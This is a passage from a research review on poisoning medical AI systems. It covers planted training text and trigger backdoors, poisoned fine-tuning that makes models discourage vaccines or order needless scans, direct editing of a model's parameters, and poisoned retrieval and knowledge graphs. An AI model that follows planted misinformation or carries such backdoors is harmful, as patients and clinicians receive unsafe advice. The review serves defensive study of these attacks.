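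The researchers put the planted text into saved copies of web pages, not onto real websites, and ran those copies through the filters of one open training set, Dolma 3. AI companies may crawl and filter differently, so the figures for their data could be higher or lower.

HALFLIFE also leaves out journal articles, which developers often collect on purpose. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) examined which sources supply clinical abbreviations, such as HTN for hypertension, in an earlier version of Dolma. Research papers were the largest source, supplying 46% of the relevant documents for the median abbreviation in one test and 33% in another. They are also the largest source of medical terms in The Pile.

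### What the text does to a new model

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of the surviving text by training models from scratch in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed in short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of all tokens. They then ran their preference test on pairs of matching sentences, where a model with no preference would score about 50%.

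The largest model scored 52.5% without planted text, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of its training data, and 71.5% at 0.1%. The first 0.001% raised the score more than the hundredfold increase that followed.

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of this preference. The largest model then scored between 53.6% and 54.6%, depending on the amount of planted text, while its clean counterpart scored 51.3%. This gap of two or three points means little, because the scores of clean models of different sizes ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%.

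Those scores come from passages formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Prose without speaker labels is closer to a brochure or an ordinary comment. At the highest dose, it shifted the largest model's preference by 18.2 points in pretraining, but no measurable preference remained after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, 9.0 points remained. If the trend continues at commercial sizes, brochure-like text would leave little lasting preference, though a test of single sentences might miss a preference that appears only in longer answers.

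### False medical statements in 0.001% of the data

Alber and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, in January 2025. They used a language model to write medical misinformation and replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile with it. They trained some models on the altered data and others on clean data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that clinicians judged whether the models' passages were harmful without knowing which model had written them.

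Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8% in poisoned models, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. They do not give the rate for clean models, so it is hard to estimate how many more patients would get a harmful answer. They also report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the training data came from unmoderated web sources.

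The planted text was plainly false. One example from NYU Langone, the team's New York hospital system, is a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A company promoting drug A would have no reason to write such a study. The experiment shows that a very small share of false text can make a medical model less safe, but it did not test whether true but one-sided text would change which drug the model names first.

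Alber's team also built a defence that checks the model's answers without changing its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links, such as "drug A treats disease B". It compares each medical statement in an answer with these links and flags any statement the graph does not support. According to NYU Langone, the defence works with any model, runs on ordinary consumer hardware and screens answers almost as fast as the model writes them.

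The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A hospital could accept that rate if a person reviews the flagged answers. But the check would miss answers that always name drug A first, because the link between drug A and high blood pressure is true and belongs in the graph.

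### Share of the data or number of documents

In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens. If an attacker always needs that share, larger training sets offer some protection, because the attacker has to get more text into them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random gibberish followed a trigger, an unusual string of characters. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

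The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by how unpredictable the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably garbled text, and the poisoned models ended training with increases of more than 200.

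The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each on average. The table uses that average to compare poisoning a fixed share of the training data with planting a fixed number of documents. The last row uses the 11 trillion tokens that NIST cites for a very large model.

| Size of training set | 0.001% of it | Same amount in documents | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
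| 12 billion tokens | 120,000 tokens | about 70 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 2.6 million tokens | about 1,550 | 0.00016% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10 million tokens | about 5,950 | 0.000042% |
| 11 trillion tokens | 110 million tokens | about 65,500 | 0.0000038% |

An attacker who needs to poison 0.001% of a trillion-token training set has to supply about 24 times as much text as one who needs 250 documents, and the difference grows as training sets get larger.

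This result does not prove that 250 articles could change a model's answers about blood pressure. The model learned to produce gibberish after a rare string that appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document trains the model to respond differently to it. Learning a false medical belief is different because a claim about a drug usually has to compete with other claims about the same drug.

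Souly and colleagues did try a second behaviour, in which a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of planted documents again mattered much more than their share of the training data, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But this behaviour, like the first, depended on a trigger. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as getting around a model's safety training.

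Anthropic also points out that getting 250 documents into the training data is harder than writing them. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts for 250 pages to survive. Rewriting software would then remove nearly all the gibberish, which survived that step in only 1.2% of documents. Gibberish is therefore the easiest kind of planted text to remove, although it is also the kind with the best evidence that a fixed number of documents is enough.

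Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether the share or the number of planted tokens matters more for shifting preferences, though they did not set out to settle this. Preferences are closer to what an interested party wants. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the data was 260,000 planted tokens for the model with 65 million parameters, and 0.001% was 284,000 for the model with 709 million. The larger model's share was ten times smaller, but the number of tokens was almost the same. Before fine-tuning, preferences shifted by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger.

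Other pairs fit this pattern less well. About 600,000 planted tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while about 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. The number of planted tokens still seems to matter more than their share of the training data, though dilution has some effect. The web probably contains little text directly arguing that Moderna is better than Pfizer or the reverse, so the training data had little to contradict the planted passages.

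### Unsupported claims that are already there

Jia and colleagues studied medical claims that were widespread online and had not been planted for an experiment. They chose 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and searched three public training sets for documents that mention both halves of a claim close together. GPT-4o then classified a sample of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The support ratio is the number of supporting documents divided by the total number of supporting and opposing documents.

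| Claim | Support ratio in Dolma | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy (an alternative diet treatment) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The claims about microchips and magnets, in the first and last rows, have the same number of supporting documents. When asked directly, all four general models that Jia and colleagues tested denied that there was evidence for microchips in vaccines. None of the three models with public training data denied the claim about magnets, which few documents online oppose. The claim about vaccines and autism has about 140 times as many supporting documents as either, but more than twice as many documents oppose it as support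 it. Jia and colleagues checked all 12 claims for two of the models and found that errors followed the support ratio more closely than the raw number of supporting documents.

Twelve claims are a small sample, and one person classified the models' answers. The result is also a correlation, so something else about the claims, such as how outlandish they sound, could explain part of it. Still, it suggests a way to reconcile the findings on share and number, which is that a document's share of the discussion of one question may matter much more than its share of the whole training set.

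A drug maker with a niche product could skew the training data about it with relatively few documents. Suppose a training set of a trillion tokens contains 400 documents comparing drug A with its rivals, and the company adds 250 that favour drug A. The additions would be a tiny part of the training set but 38% of the documents making that comparison. Selective publication would have a similar effect, because keeping unfavourable trials out of journals raises the share of favourable text without adding any.

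Specialised facts may be harder to change with any single document than common ones, even when fewer documents support them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements. Answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, even with equal exposure. The answers also changed suddenly. When all the added text was false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens, so a model that shows no effect from some planted text could still change with slightly more.

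The wording of a question also affects the answer. When Jia and colleagues asked general models whether there was evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 31% did. (Chelation removes metals from the body.) Models with extra medical training did no better overall, supporting the claims in 17% and 27% of answers, respectively.

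Most of the supporting documents in Dolma came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from research papers. A developer could remove many of them by excluding those kinds of sites, but that would not help with the problems in the journals themselves, and it would remove useful material. For example, more than half the documents that explain one abbreviation for breast milk came from patient forums.

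### From a false fact to a wrong decision

All the experiments so far measured what a model writes or which sentence it assigns a higher probability. A clinical system may use a fact several steps before it gives any advice, so Tian and Rizoiu asked whether a false fact also changes the decisions that depend on it.

The researchers used capital cities, where the right answer is clear. They trained one copy of each model on 1,000 true statements about a country's capital and another on 1,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and kept the rest of the training the same. When they compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the falsely trained copies of eight models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

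The next test was a guessing game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards with city names. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fit the answers. The questions overlapped enough that one wrong answer could not change the result. Copies trained on the false facts led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than copies trained on the true facts did. The false facts had far less effect in the game than on answers to direct questions.

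The opposite also happened. In a run with half as many false statements, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 boards on which the program switched from the right card to the false one. Two truthfully trained copies would have differed in this way on about three. The false training had nearly wiped out the model's preference for the true answer without reversing it, so someone who only asked direct questions would have recorded those 15 facts as undamaged.

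Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one model by training it on true statements. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After the repair, the model favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A clean model with the same extra training reached 88.4%. In the other version, false statements stood beside true ones, and the repaired model reached 82.7%. Medicine is more like the second version, because misleading papers add to the sound ones and rarely replace them. Each result comes from a single model and a few runs.

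For a more realistic test, the researchers used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 answers included the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

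The researchers also varied the number and the wording of the passages separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, and the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false statements about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the wrong number and accurate wording led to no such statements. Spin in a trial's abstract can similarly pair correct numbers with misleading wording. If medical text works the same way, a developer who checks only the numbers in a model's answers against the trial data would miss much of the problem.

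However, the Facebook posts made up 1.76% of the added training text, more than a thousand times the share in the *Nature Medicine* experiment. It is not yet known whether a wording effect this strong would appear if the same posts were a tiny part of a normal training set.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

The largest changes in medical advice come from fine-tuning. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models write either ordinary or deliberately harmful advice for real patient notes. They then fine-tuned several models on the results and tested them on recommending vaccines, prescribing drugs and ordering scans.

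| Advice from GPT-4o | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends a CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Newer models were no safer, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was more vulnerable to poisoning than the older Llama 2 models. Poisoned models need to be compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, because fine-tuning can change a model's advice a great deal even when every example is sound. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters recommended vaccines for 8.0% of patients before any fine-tuning and for 86.6% after clean fine-tuning.

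The extra scans are the most relevant result for an interested party, because anyone who sells scans would profit from a model that orders them for nearly everybody. As with drug A, no single recommendation would look like an attack, since a scan is often a reasonable choice.

But the attack needed a substantial share of poisoned examples. The effect grew with that share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Attacks that depend on a trigger need a far smaller share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. A company trying to change a model's everyday advice would have to control much of the fine-tuning set, which the developer would probably notice.

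Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the attack inside the models. Fine-tuning often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which had larger values in the poisoned Llama 3.3 models than in unpoisoned ones. Shrinking the largest of these values reduced the success of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72%, but it did less against the attacks that had worked best. This method requires access to the model's parameters.

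### Why benchmark scores miss the change

A hospital that buys a medical model will probably look at its exam scores first. If ten questions on a 1,000-question exam cover the poisoned subject, and the poisoned model gets all ten wrong when a clean one would have got them right, the score falls by one percentage point. Yang and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.1 points for MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, so a drop of that size could easily be chance.

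Most of the measured differences are small. On MedQA, the model that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2%, and its clean counterpart scored 80.8%. The model that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. The model that discouraged vaccines scored 3.1 points lower on MedQA and 3.7 points lower on a second benchmark, MedMCQA. The MedMCQA drop is larger than chance would usually produce, but a buyer would have no clean copy to compare with and no reason to connect the loss with vaccines.

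A model's benchmark score can drop sharply after training on false text for reasons other than the falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about the spleen and tested it on a benchmark of 14,042 questions covering many subjects. Its score was 8.0 points below the original model's overall and 15.6 points below on anatomy. A copy trained the same way on true statements scored only 0.2 points higher overall than the one trained on false statements. Nearly all of the overall decline therefore came from the extra training itself, which tends to make a model lose some of what it learned before.

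### Editing the model directly

Someone with access to a model's files can insert a false fact without writing any training documents. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* by changing about 1.1% of a model's parameters. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table, where the internal pattern for a drug brings up what the model has learned about that drug. The researchers calculated a change to one such layer that made the pattern bring up a false association.

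One study tested 1,025 false biomedical facts by editing them directly into language models. The edited models gave the false answers even when the questions were reworded, and they scored the same as before on a general measure of text prediction. In a second test, with statements based on US medical licensing questions, a Llama 3 model changed its answer 36% of the time. Direct editing worked better than training the model on the false statements and damaged its other knowledge less.

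One of the paper's examples closely resembles the case of drug A. A drug maker could profit if an edited model listed beta-blockers, an older class of heart drug, as the only first treatment for high blood pressure, which guidelines do not recommend. The company would need to change the model's files, perhaps by altering an openly available model and sharing the copy for others to build on. Publishing papers does not give a company that access, and papers can influence a model only if developers choose to train on them. Even then, what the model learns also depends on the rest of the training data.

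## False documents that an AI system looks up

Text that is not in a model's training data can still affect its answers if the system retrieves it. This can happen within a day of the text going online, much sooner than text can affect answers through training.

### From a question to an answer

A retrieval system combines a collection of documents, a program called a retriever that searches them, and a language model that writes the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *PoisonedRAG*. The retriever converts each text in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. It converts the question in the same way and scores every text by how similar its embedding is to the question's. The model receives the question and the few highest-scoring texts, and writes its answer from those texts.

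One common score is cosine similarity. If the retriever scales every embedding to the same length of 1, the score is

similarity = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

where the q's are the numbers for the question and the d's are the numbers for the document. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question "Which drug should I start for high blood pressure?" becomes (0.8, 0.6). A review of blood-pressure drugs at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A page about knee surgery at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

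With invented scores for a system that passes three texts to the model, the result might look like this:

| Document | Similarity | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Page by the maker of drug A, headed "Which drug should I start for high blood pressure?" | 0.97 | Yes |
| Review comparing drugs A, B, C and D | 0.96 | Yes |
| National guideline on hypertension | 0.91 | Yes |
| Trial of drug C against drug A in older adults | 0.84 | No |
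| Page about knee surgery | 0.00 | No |

The similarity score measures whether a text is about the same thing as the question, not whether the text is true or who paid for it. A page that uses a patient's own words can outscore a trial report written in technical language. Commercial products usually combine similarity with other signals, such as a site's reputation or a page's age, but companies rarely publish the details.

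### Two gates

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to select it for the question, and the model has to give the planted answer after reading it. The chance that the text changes an answer is therefore

P(changes the answer) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, once retrieved)

"Followed" has to mean that the model gives an answer it would not have given without the text. In the earlier example, an assistant named drug A first in 2,500 of 10,000 answers before the company did anything. Suppose the company publishes a page that the retriever selects for 2,000 of the 10,000 questions. The assistant names drug A first in 1,000 of those answers, but it would have done so in about 500 without the page. The page has changed 500 of the 2,000 answers, or 25%. Its overall effect is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of all answers, or 500 extra first mentions a month.

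| Invented text about drug A | Retrieved | Followed, once retrieved | Answers changed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary promotional page | 20% | 25% | 500 |
| Crude falsehood that closely matches patients' questions | 60% | 2% | 120 |
| Persuasive article that few questions bring up | 3% | 60% | 180 |

A text that is very likely to meet one condition can still have little effect if it is unlikely to meet the other. For the same reason, a defence that halves the chance of meeting either one of the conditions halves the effect.

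The chance that a text is retrieved also depends on whether it gets into the collection. If only one in ten promotional pages got in, the 5% would fall to 0.5%. In nearly all laboratory studies, researchers skip this step by adding the planted text to the collection themselves.

### Bixonimania

One experiment did use the open web. In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a condition called bixonimania and described it in online posts. It supposedly came from looking at screens and caused sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids. Over the next two months, she uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site where researchers share papers before peer review. She had ethics oversight and filled the papers with signs that they were fake.

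Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* lists some of the signs that the disease was fake. The disease's name ends in "-mania", a suffix used in psychiatry, so no real eye condition would have it. The fictional author worked at a fictional university in "Nova City, California". The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for her work aboard the USS Enterprise, and the listed funder was the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation".

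By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light and advised users to see an eye specialist. The search tool Perplexity stated that one person in 90,000 had it. ChatGPT diagnosed it in people who described their symptoms.

A peer-reviewed article then cited one of the fake preprints and presented bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. The journal retracted the article only after *Nature* contacted it. Until then, an AI system restricted to peer-reviewed journals could have retrieved an article that treated the condition as real. The human authors, reviewers and editors had also missed the signs that the preprint was fake, or had never opened it.

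The experiment shows that false medical text from one person can reach the users of several major chatbots within weeks, without access to any company's systems. It doesn't show how the chatbots got the text. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so retrieval is the likelier explanation for answers that appeared in April. But companies also update models between releases, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model retrieved the claim or learned it in training.

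Some answers are weaker evidence than others. A chatbot asked "What is bixonimania?" might make up a plausible condition for any strange word, because the question implies that the condition exists. Jia and colleagues found that models supported unproven treatments about three times as often when the question took them for granted. A good control would be to ask about a second invented word that nobody had published anything about. ChatGPT's diagnoses are more convincing because the users had mentioned only symptoms, so it must have got the name from another source. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* gives the same account of ChatGPT.

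Bixonimania was also an unusually easy case. Any search for the word would find Osmanovic Thunström's texts, and no other document existed to contradict them, so both chances in the formula were probably close to their maximum. Drug A, by contrast, has thousands of documents about it and its rivals. The nearest commercial equivalent to bixonimania may be a newly coined diagnosis or a new supplement that only its promoters write about at first.

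*Nature* published a news feature about the experiment in April 2026. About a month later, according to Hindustan Times, ChatGPT answered that it did not recognise bixonimania as a standard medical term. The reason is unclear, but ChatGPT may have answered without searching the web, because a search should have found the many articles that explained the hoax by then.

### When the planted text has competition

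Most research on poisoned retrieval builds on Zou and colleagues' study, which first appeared in February 2024. They chose questions from three public test sets and picked a wrong answer for each, such as Tim Cook when the question was who runs OpenAI. They added five short texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. Although the simulated attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions in one test set. With five earlier methods, the rate stayed below 70%.

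Five texts are about one in 536,000 of that collection. The proportion hardly matters, because the model reads only the few texts that the retriever selects, and the planted texts compete only with documents on the same question. Jia and colleagues' results suggested something similar about training.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. If a system retrieves five texts, and all the genuine ones are correct, at least three have to be planted. The chance that the system follows the planted texts therefore depends on how many of them it retrieves together, and twenty similar pages about drug A could have more than twenty times the effect of one. Later researchers have tried to remove this requirement. Chang, Li and colleagues, in *One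 Shot Dominance*, report an attack that succeeds with a single planted document.

Zou and colleagues tried several defences and found them insufficient. One was to reword the question before searching, in case the planted text matched only its exact wording. Another was to reject texts with high perplexity, meaning those that a language model predicts poorly. This helps against gibberish, but a well-written falsehood is about as predictable as any other prose.

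The 97% figure was measured under conditions very different from those of a medical product. The questions had short factual answers, the attacker knew in advance which questions users would ask, and the researchers put the texts directly into the collection. Zou and colleagues list biased product recommendations among the possible uses of the attack. But getting a system to prefer one of four suitable drugs could be easier than getting it to name the wrong chief executive, because the model has no single correct answer to recall, or harder, because many documents compare the drugs.

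### What the model already knows

Models usually know a good deal about medicine before they retrieve anything, and this knowledge can protect them from false documents. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* by giving models documents directly, without a search. Their questions came from a public test of health misinformation, in which expert assessors had labelled documents as helpful, harmful or neutral. They also used misleading documents that language models had generated from the helpful ones.

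The misleading documents substantially reduced how often the models agreed with the correct answer. The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than false claims about other health subjects, and the researchers suggest that training after pretraining protects models better on some subjects than on others. Few developers are likely to have trained a model specifically to resist claims about the order in which to list four blood-pressure drugs.

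Tests of poisoned text need a control, because a model may get a hard question wrong without any poison. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) includes one in its new benchmark, which is based on medical exam questions. Each question with a poisoned passage has a matching clean version, which makes it easier to attribute a drop in accuracy to the poison. Reviewers who did not know the intended answers judged 93.9% of the accepted poisoned texts to be plausible and to support a wrong answer.

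### X-rays with altered reports

Some medical systems retrieve images as well as text. Given a patient's X-ray, such a system finds the most similar X-ray in an archive and gives the model that image with its written report. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added altered image-report pairs to such archives. The altered pairs made up less than 1% of each archive. Unlike Zou's attacker, theirs did not know what questions users would ask, but had a sample of data similar to the archive's.

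To make the system retrieve the false image-report pairs, the researchers changed the images too slightly for a person to notice but enough to resemble many other images in the retriever's embeddings. To make it follow the reports, they changed judgments on which doctors can reasonably differ, such as how severe a finding is, which of two similar-looking diseases it suggests, or how soon the patient needs another scan. They avoided obvious errors because models tend to correct those from their own medical knowledge.

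The table shows results for multiple-choice questions about MIMIC-CXR, a large set of hospital chest X-rays. The scores are adjusted for guessing, so 0 means no better than chance and 100 means every answer was correct. The poisoned archive column shows results for one of the retrievers tested, and the last column covers only the questions for which the retriever selected an altered pair.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean archive | Poisoned archive | Altered pair retrieved |
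|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 69.6 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34.0 | 52.7 | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 59.3 | 66.4 | 61.4 | 30.2 |

A clean archive improved every model's score. When the retriever selected an altered pair, every model did much worse than with no archive. Better models were affected too. Compared with the clean archive, GPT-5 lost 37 points and GPT-4o lost 35.

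These scores also allow an estimate of how often the retriever selected an altered pair. If GPT-5 scored 81.2 with a genuine pair and 44.4 with an altered one, its overall score of 70.3 implies that about 30% of questions brought up an altered pair. The same calculation gives 14% for Claude and 42% for Gemini, although the retriever was the same. The estimate is therefore very rough, partly because the clean scores are averages over several retrievers, but it still suggests that a small number of altered pairs can come up for a sizeable share of questions.

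Performance fell by an average of 8.78% across all models and tasks compared with clean archives. It recovered when the researchers removed either the image changes or the report changes, as the formula predicts. Filters for unusual images, unusual text or reports that did not match their images had almost no effect on how often the altered pairs came up.

The attack is hard to carry out against a real hospital because an outsider normally cannot add X-rays to its archive, though an employee, a contractor or the supplier of a ready-made image collection might be able to. In the experiment, which used public datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides, the model received only the most similar image. A system that retrieved several would give the genuine reports more influence. The attack has not been tested on CT or MRI scans.

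An AI model tends to accept a retrieved claim that only shifts a matter of judgement, but to correct one that contradicts what it learned in training. This is useful to an interested party because commercial medical writing is largely about matters of judgement, such as how serious a mild condition is and how early to treat it.

### Systems that turn documents into a graph

Some newer systems use a language model to turn the documents into a knowledge graph, then answer questions by following its links instead of searching the documents directly. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes planted text less effective, using four sets of about 300 questions each.

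For medical questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 69.5% of the time with ordinary retrieval, compared with 58.9% and 56.8% with two graph-based systems, GraphRAG and LightRAG. The graph reduces the attack's success for two reasons. The language model that builds it often leaves out a false statement that appears alongside true ones. The system also favours drugs, diseases and other items that have many links, and a newly planted item has few. GraphRAG lowered the success rate least in medicine, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 30.8 for general knowledge.

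The researchers then designed an attack for graphs that plants a false link several questions rely on. For instance, a false link between drug A and kidney protection could affect answers about patients with diabetes, patients with kidney disease and older patients, and a single text might be enough to plant it. The attack raised the success rate on medical questions to 73.8%. Rewording the questions lowered it by only about two points, because the reworded questions still led to the same links.

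The test systems used a small model, GPT-4o mini, and the questions all required combining at least two facts. The simulated attacker also knew the target questions. A clinical product would probably use a stronger model and include only selected sources, but the idea that an attacker can use one false link for many questions does not depend on the model's strength or how sources are selected.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

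Researchers also build knowledge graphs from the medical literature to look for new uses for drugs. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues used their tool, Scorpius, to test whether one machine-written abstract could change how such a graph ranks drugs for a disease. The graph came from 3,818,528 abstracts and linked 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

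Software reads the abstracts and adds a link to the graph whenever a sentence relates, say, a drug to a disease. It then represents each drug, disease and type of link as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers until linked pairs score higher than unlinked ones. In one of the three methods tested, the score is u₁r₁v₁ + u₂r₂v₂ + …, where u is the list for the drug, r the list for the relation "treats" and v the list for the disease. Sorting all the drugs by this score ranks them for the disease.

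The researchers first added a single false link between a drug and a disease directly to the graph. This raised the share of tested drugs that ranked in the top ten for their disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, and nearly half ranked first. One link can have this much effect because a typical item in the graph has only about ten links.

They next tested whether false text would produce a false link. For 2,000 unconnected pairs of drugs and diseases, they replaced the names in a real abstract. At least 30% of these crude fakes led the software to record the link. If the two results applied to the same pairs, about 0.30 × 0.643, or 19%, of such fakes would put a drug in the top ten. This uses the earlier formula, with "recorded as a link" in place of "retrieved".

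Scorpius estimates which missing link in the graph would help the drug most without looking suspicious, then uses language models to write a fluent abstract containing it. The link may connect the drug to a gene or another drug close to the disease rather than to the disease itself, so a reader checking abstracts for false claims about treatment could miss it. The researchers report that adding one abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Human evaluators could not easily tell these abstracts from ones written by people.

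The main defence removes links that look implausible given the rest of the graph, at a low, medium or high setting. Scorpius improved the drugs' rankings substantially at the low and medium settings and much less at the high one, but the high setting also removes many genuine links and makes the rankings less accurate. The main text does not give the setting for the 71.3% figure, which may be considerably lower at the high setting. A second defence used GPT-4 to screen the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false ones passed even a strict version.

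What the graph contains also matters:

- A graph built from preprints was easier to poison than one of the same size built from Medline, a database of mostly peer-reviewed articles. Yang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the better quality of reviewed papers.
- Larger graphs with more kinds of information resisted better, though Scorpius still worked well at the low setting on one with 120,000 items.
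- Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones. The main test used the 80 drugs that appear most often in the literature, so for a newly launched product its results may be too low.
- Promoting a drug for every disease at once was much harder with a single abstract.

The researchers added the abstracts to their own copy of the collection and never submitted one to a journal or preprint server. The rankings also do not reach patients directly. Scientists use them to choose which drugs to investigate, and a false candidate would still have to get through laboratory work and trials. But companies do use such graphs. MindRank, according to the paper, used one to help find a drug candidate, so a successful attack could at least waste research money or attract attention to a product.

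The results also matter for the knowledge-graph check that Alber's team built. If software had built that graph from the literature, a false abstract could add a link supporting its own claim, and the claim would then pass the check. Anyone who relies on such a graph to catch errors needs to know which documents it was built from and who can add new ones.

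## How models weigh sponsored, spun and repeated evidence

Most of a clinical AI system's information about a drug comes from real trials, many of them funded by the company that sells it. A careful reviewer checks whether a paper's conclusion matches the result for its primary outcome, and whether two papers describe the same patients. Language models can often make these checks when asked, but the results frequently don't affect how they weigh the evidence.

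### Spin in abstracts

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models the abstracts of 30 cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on any primary outcome. Each abstract came in two versions: the published one, which overstated the benefit, and one that researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drug names. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

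One pair of abstracts describes a breast cancer trial that found no significant difference in how soon the disease progressed (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The published abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewritten abstract concluded that it was "not more effective".

On average, the models rated the spun versions 3.38 points higher. Clinicians and cancer researchers rated the spun versions of the same abstracts 0.71 points higher in a 2014 experiment, and all 22 models shifted more than that. Some difference in rating is reasonable because the two versions differ in more than tone. The rewritten breast cancer abstract, for example, adds death rates and leaves out a secondary outcome. But the clinicians and researchers read the same versions, so these differences cannot explain why the models' ratings shifted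 almost five times as much.

An inability to recognise spin cannot explain the models' larger shift either. When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even the models that scored above 80% on this task shifted more than the clinicians.

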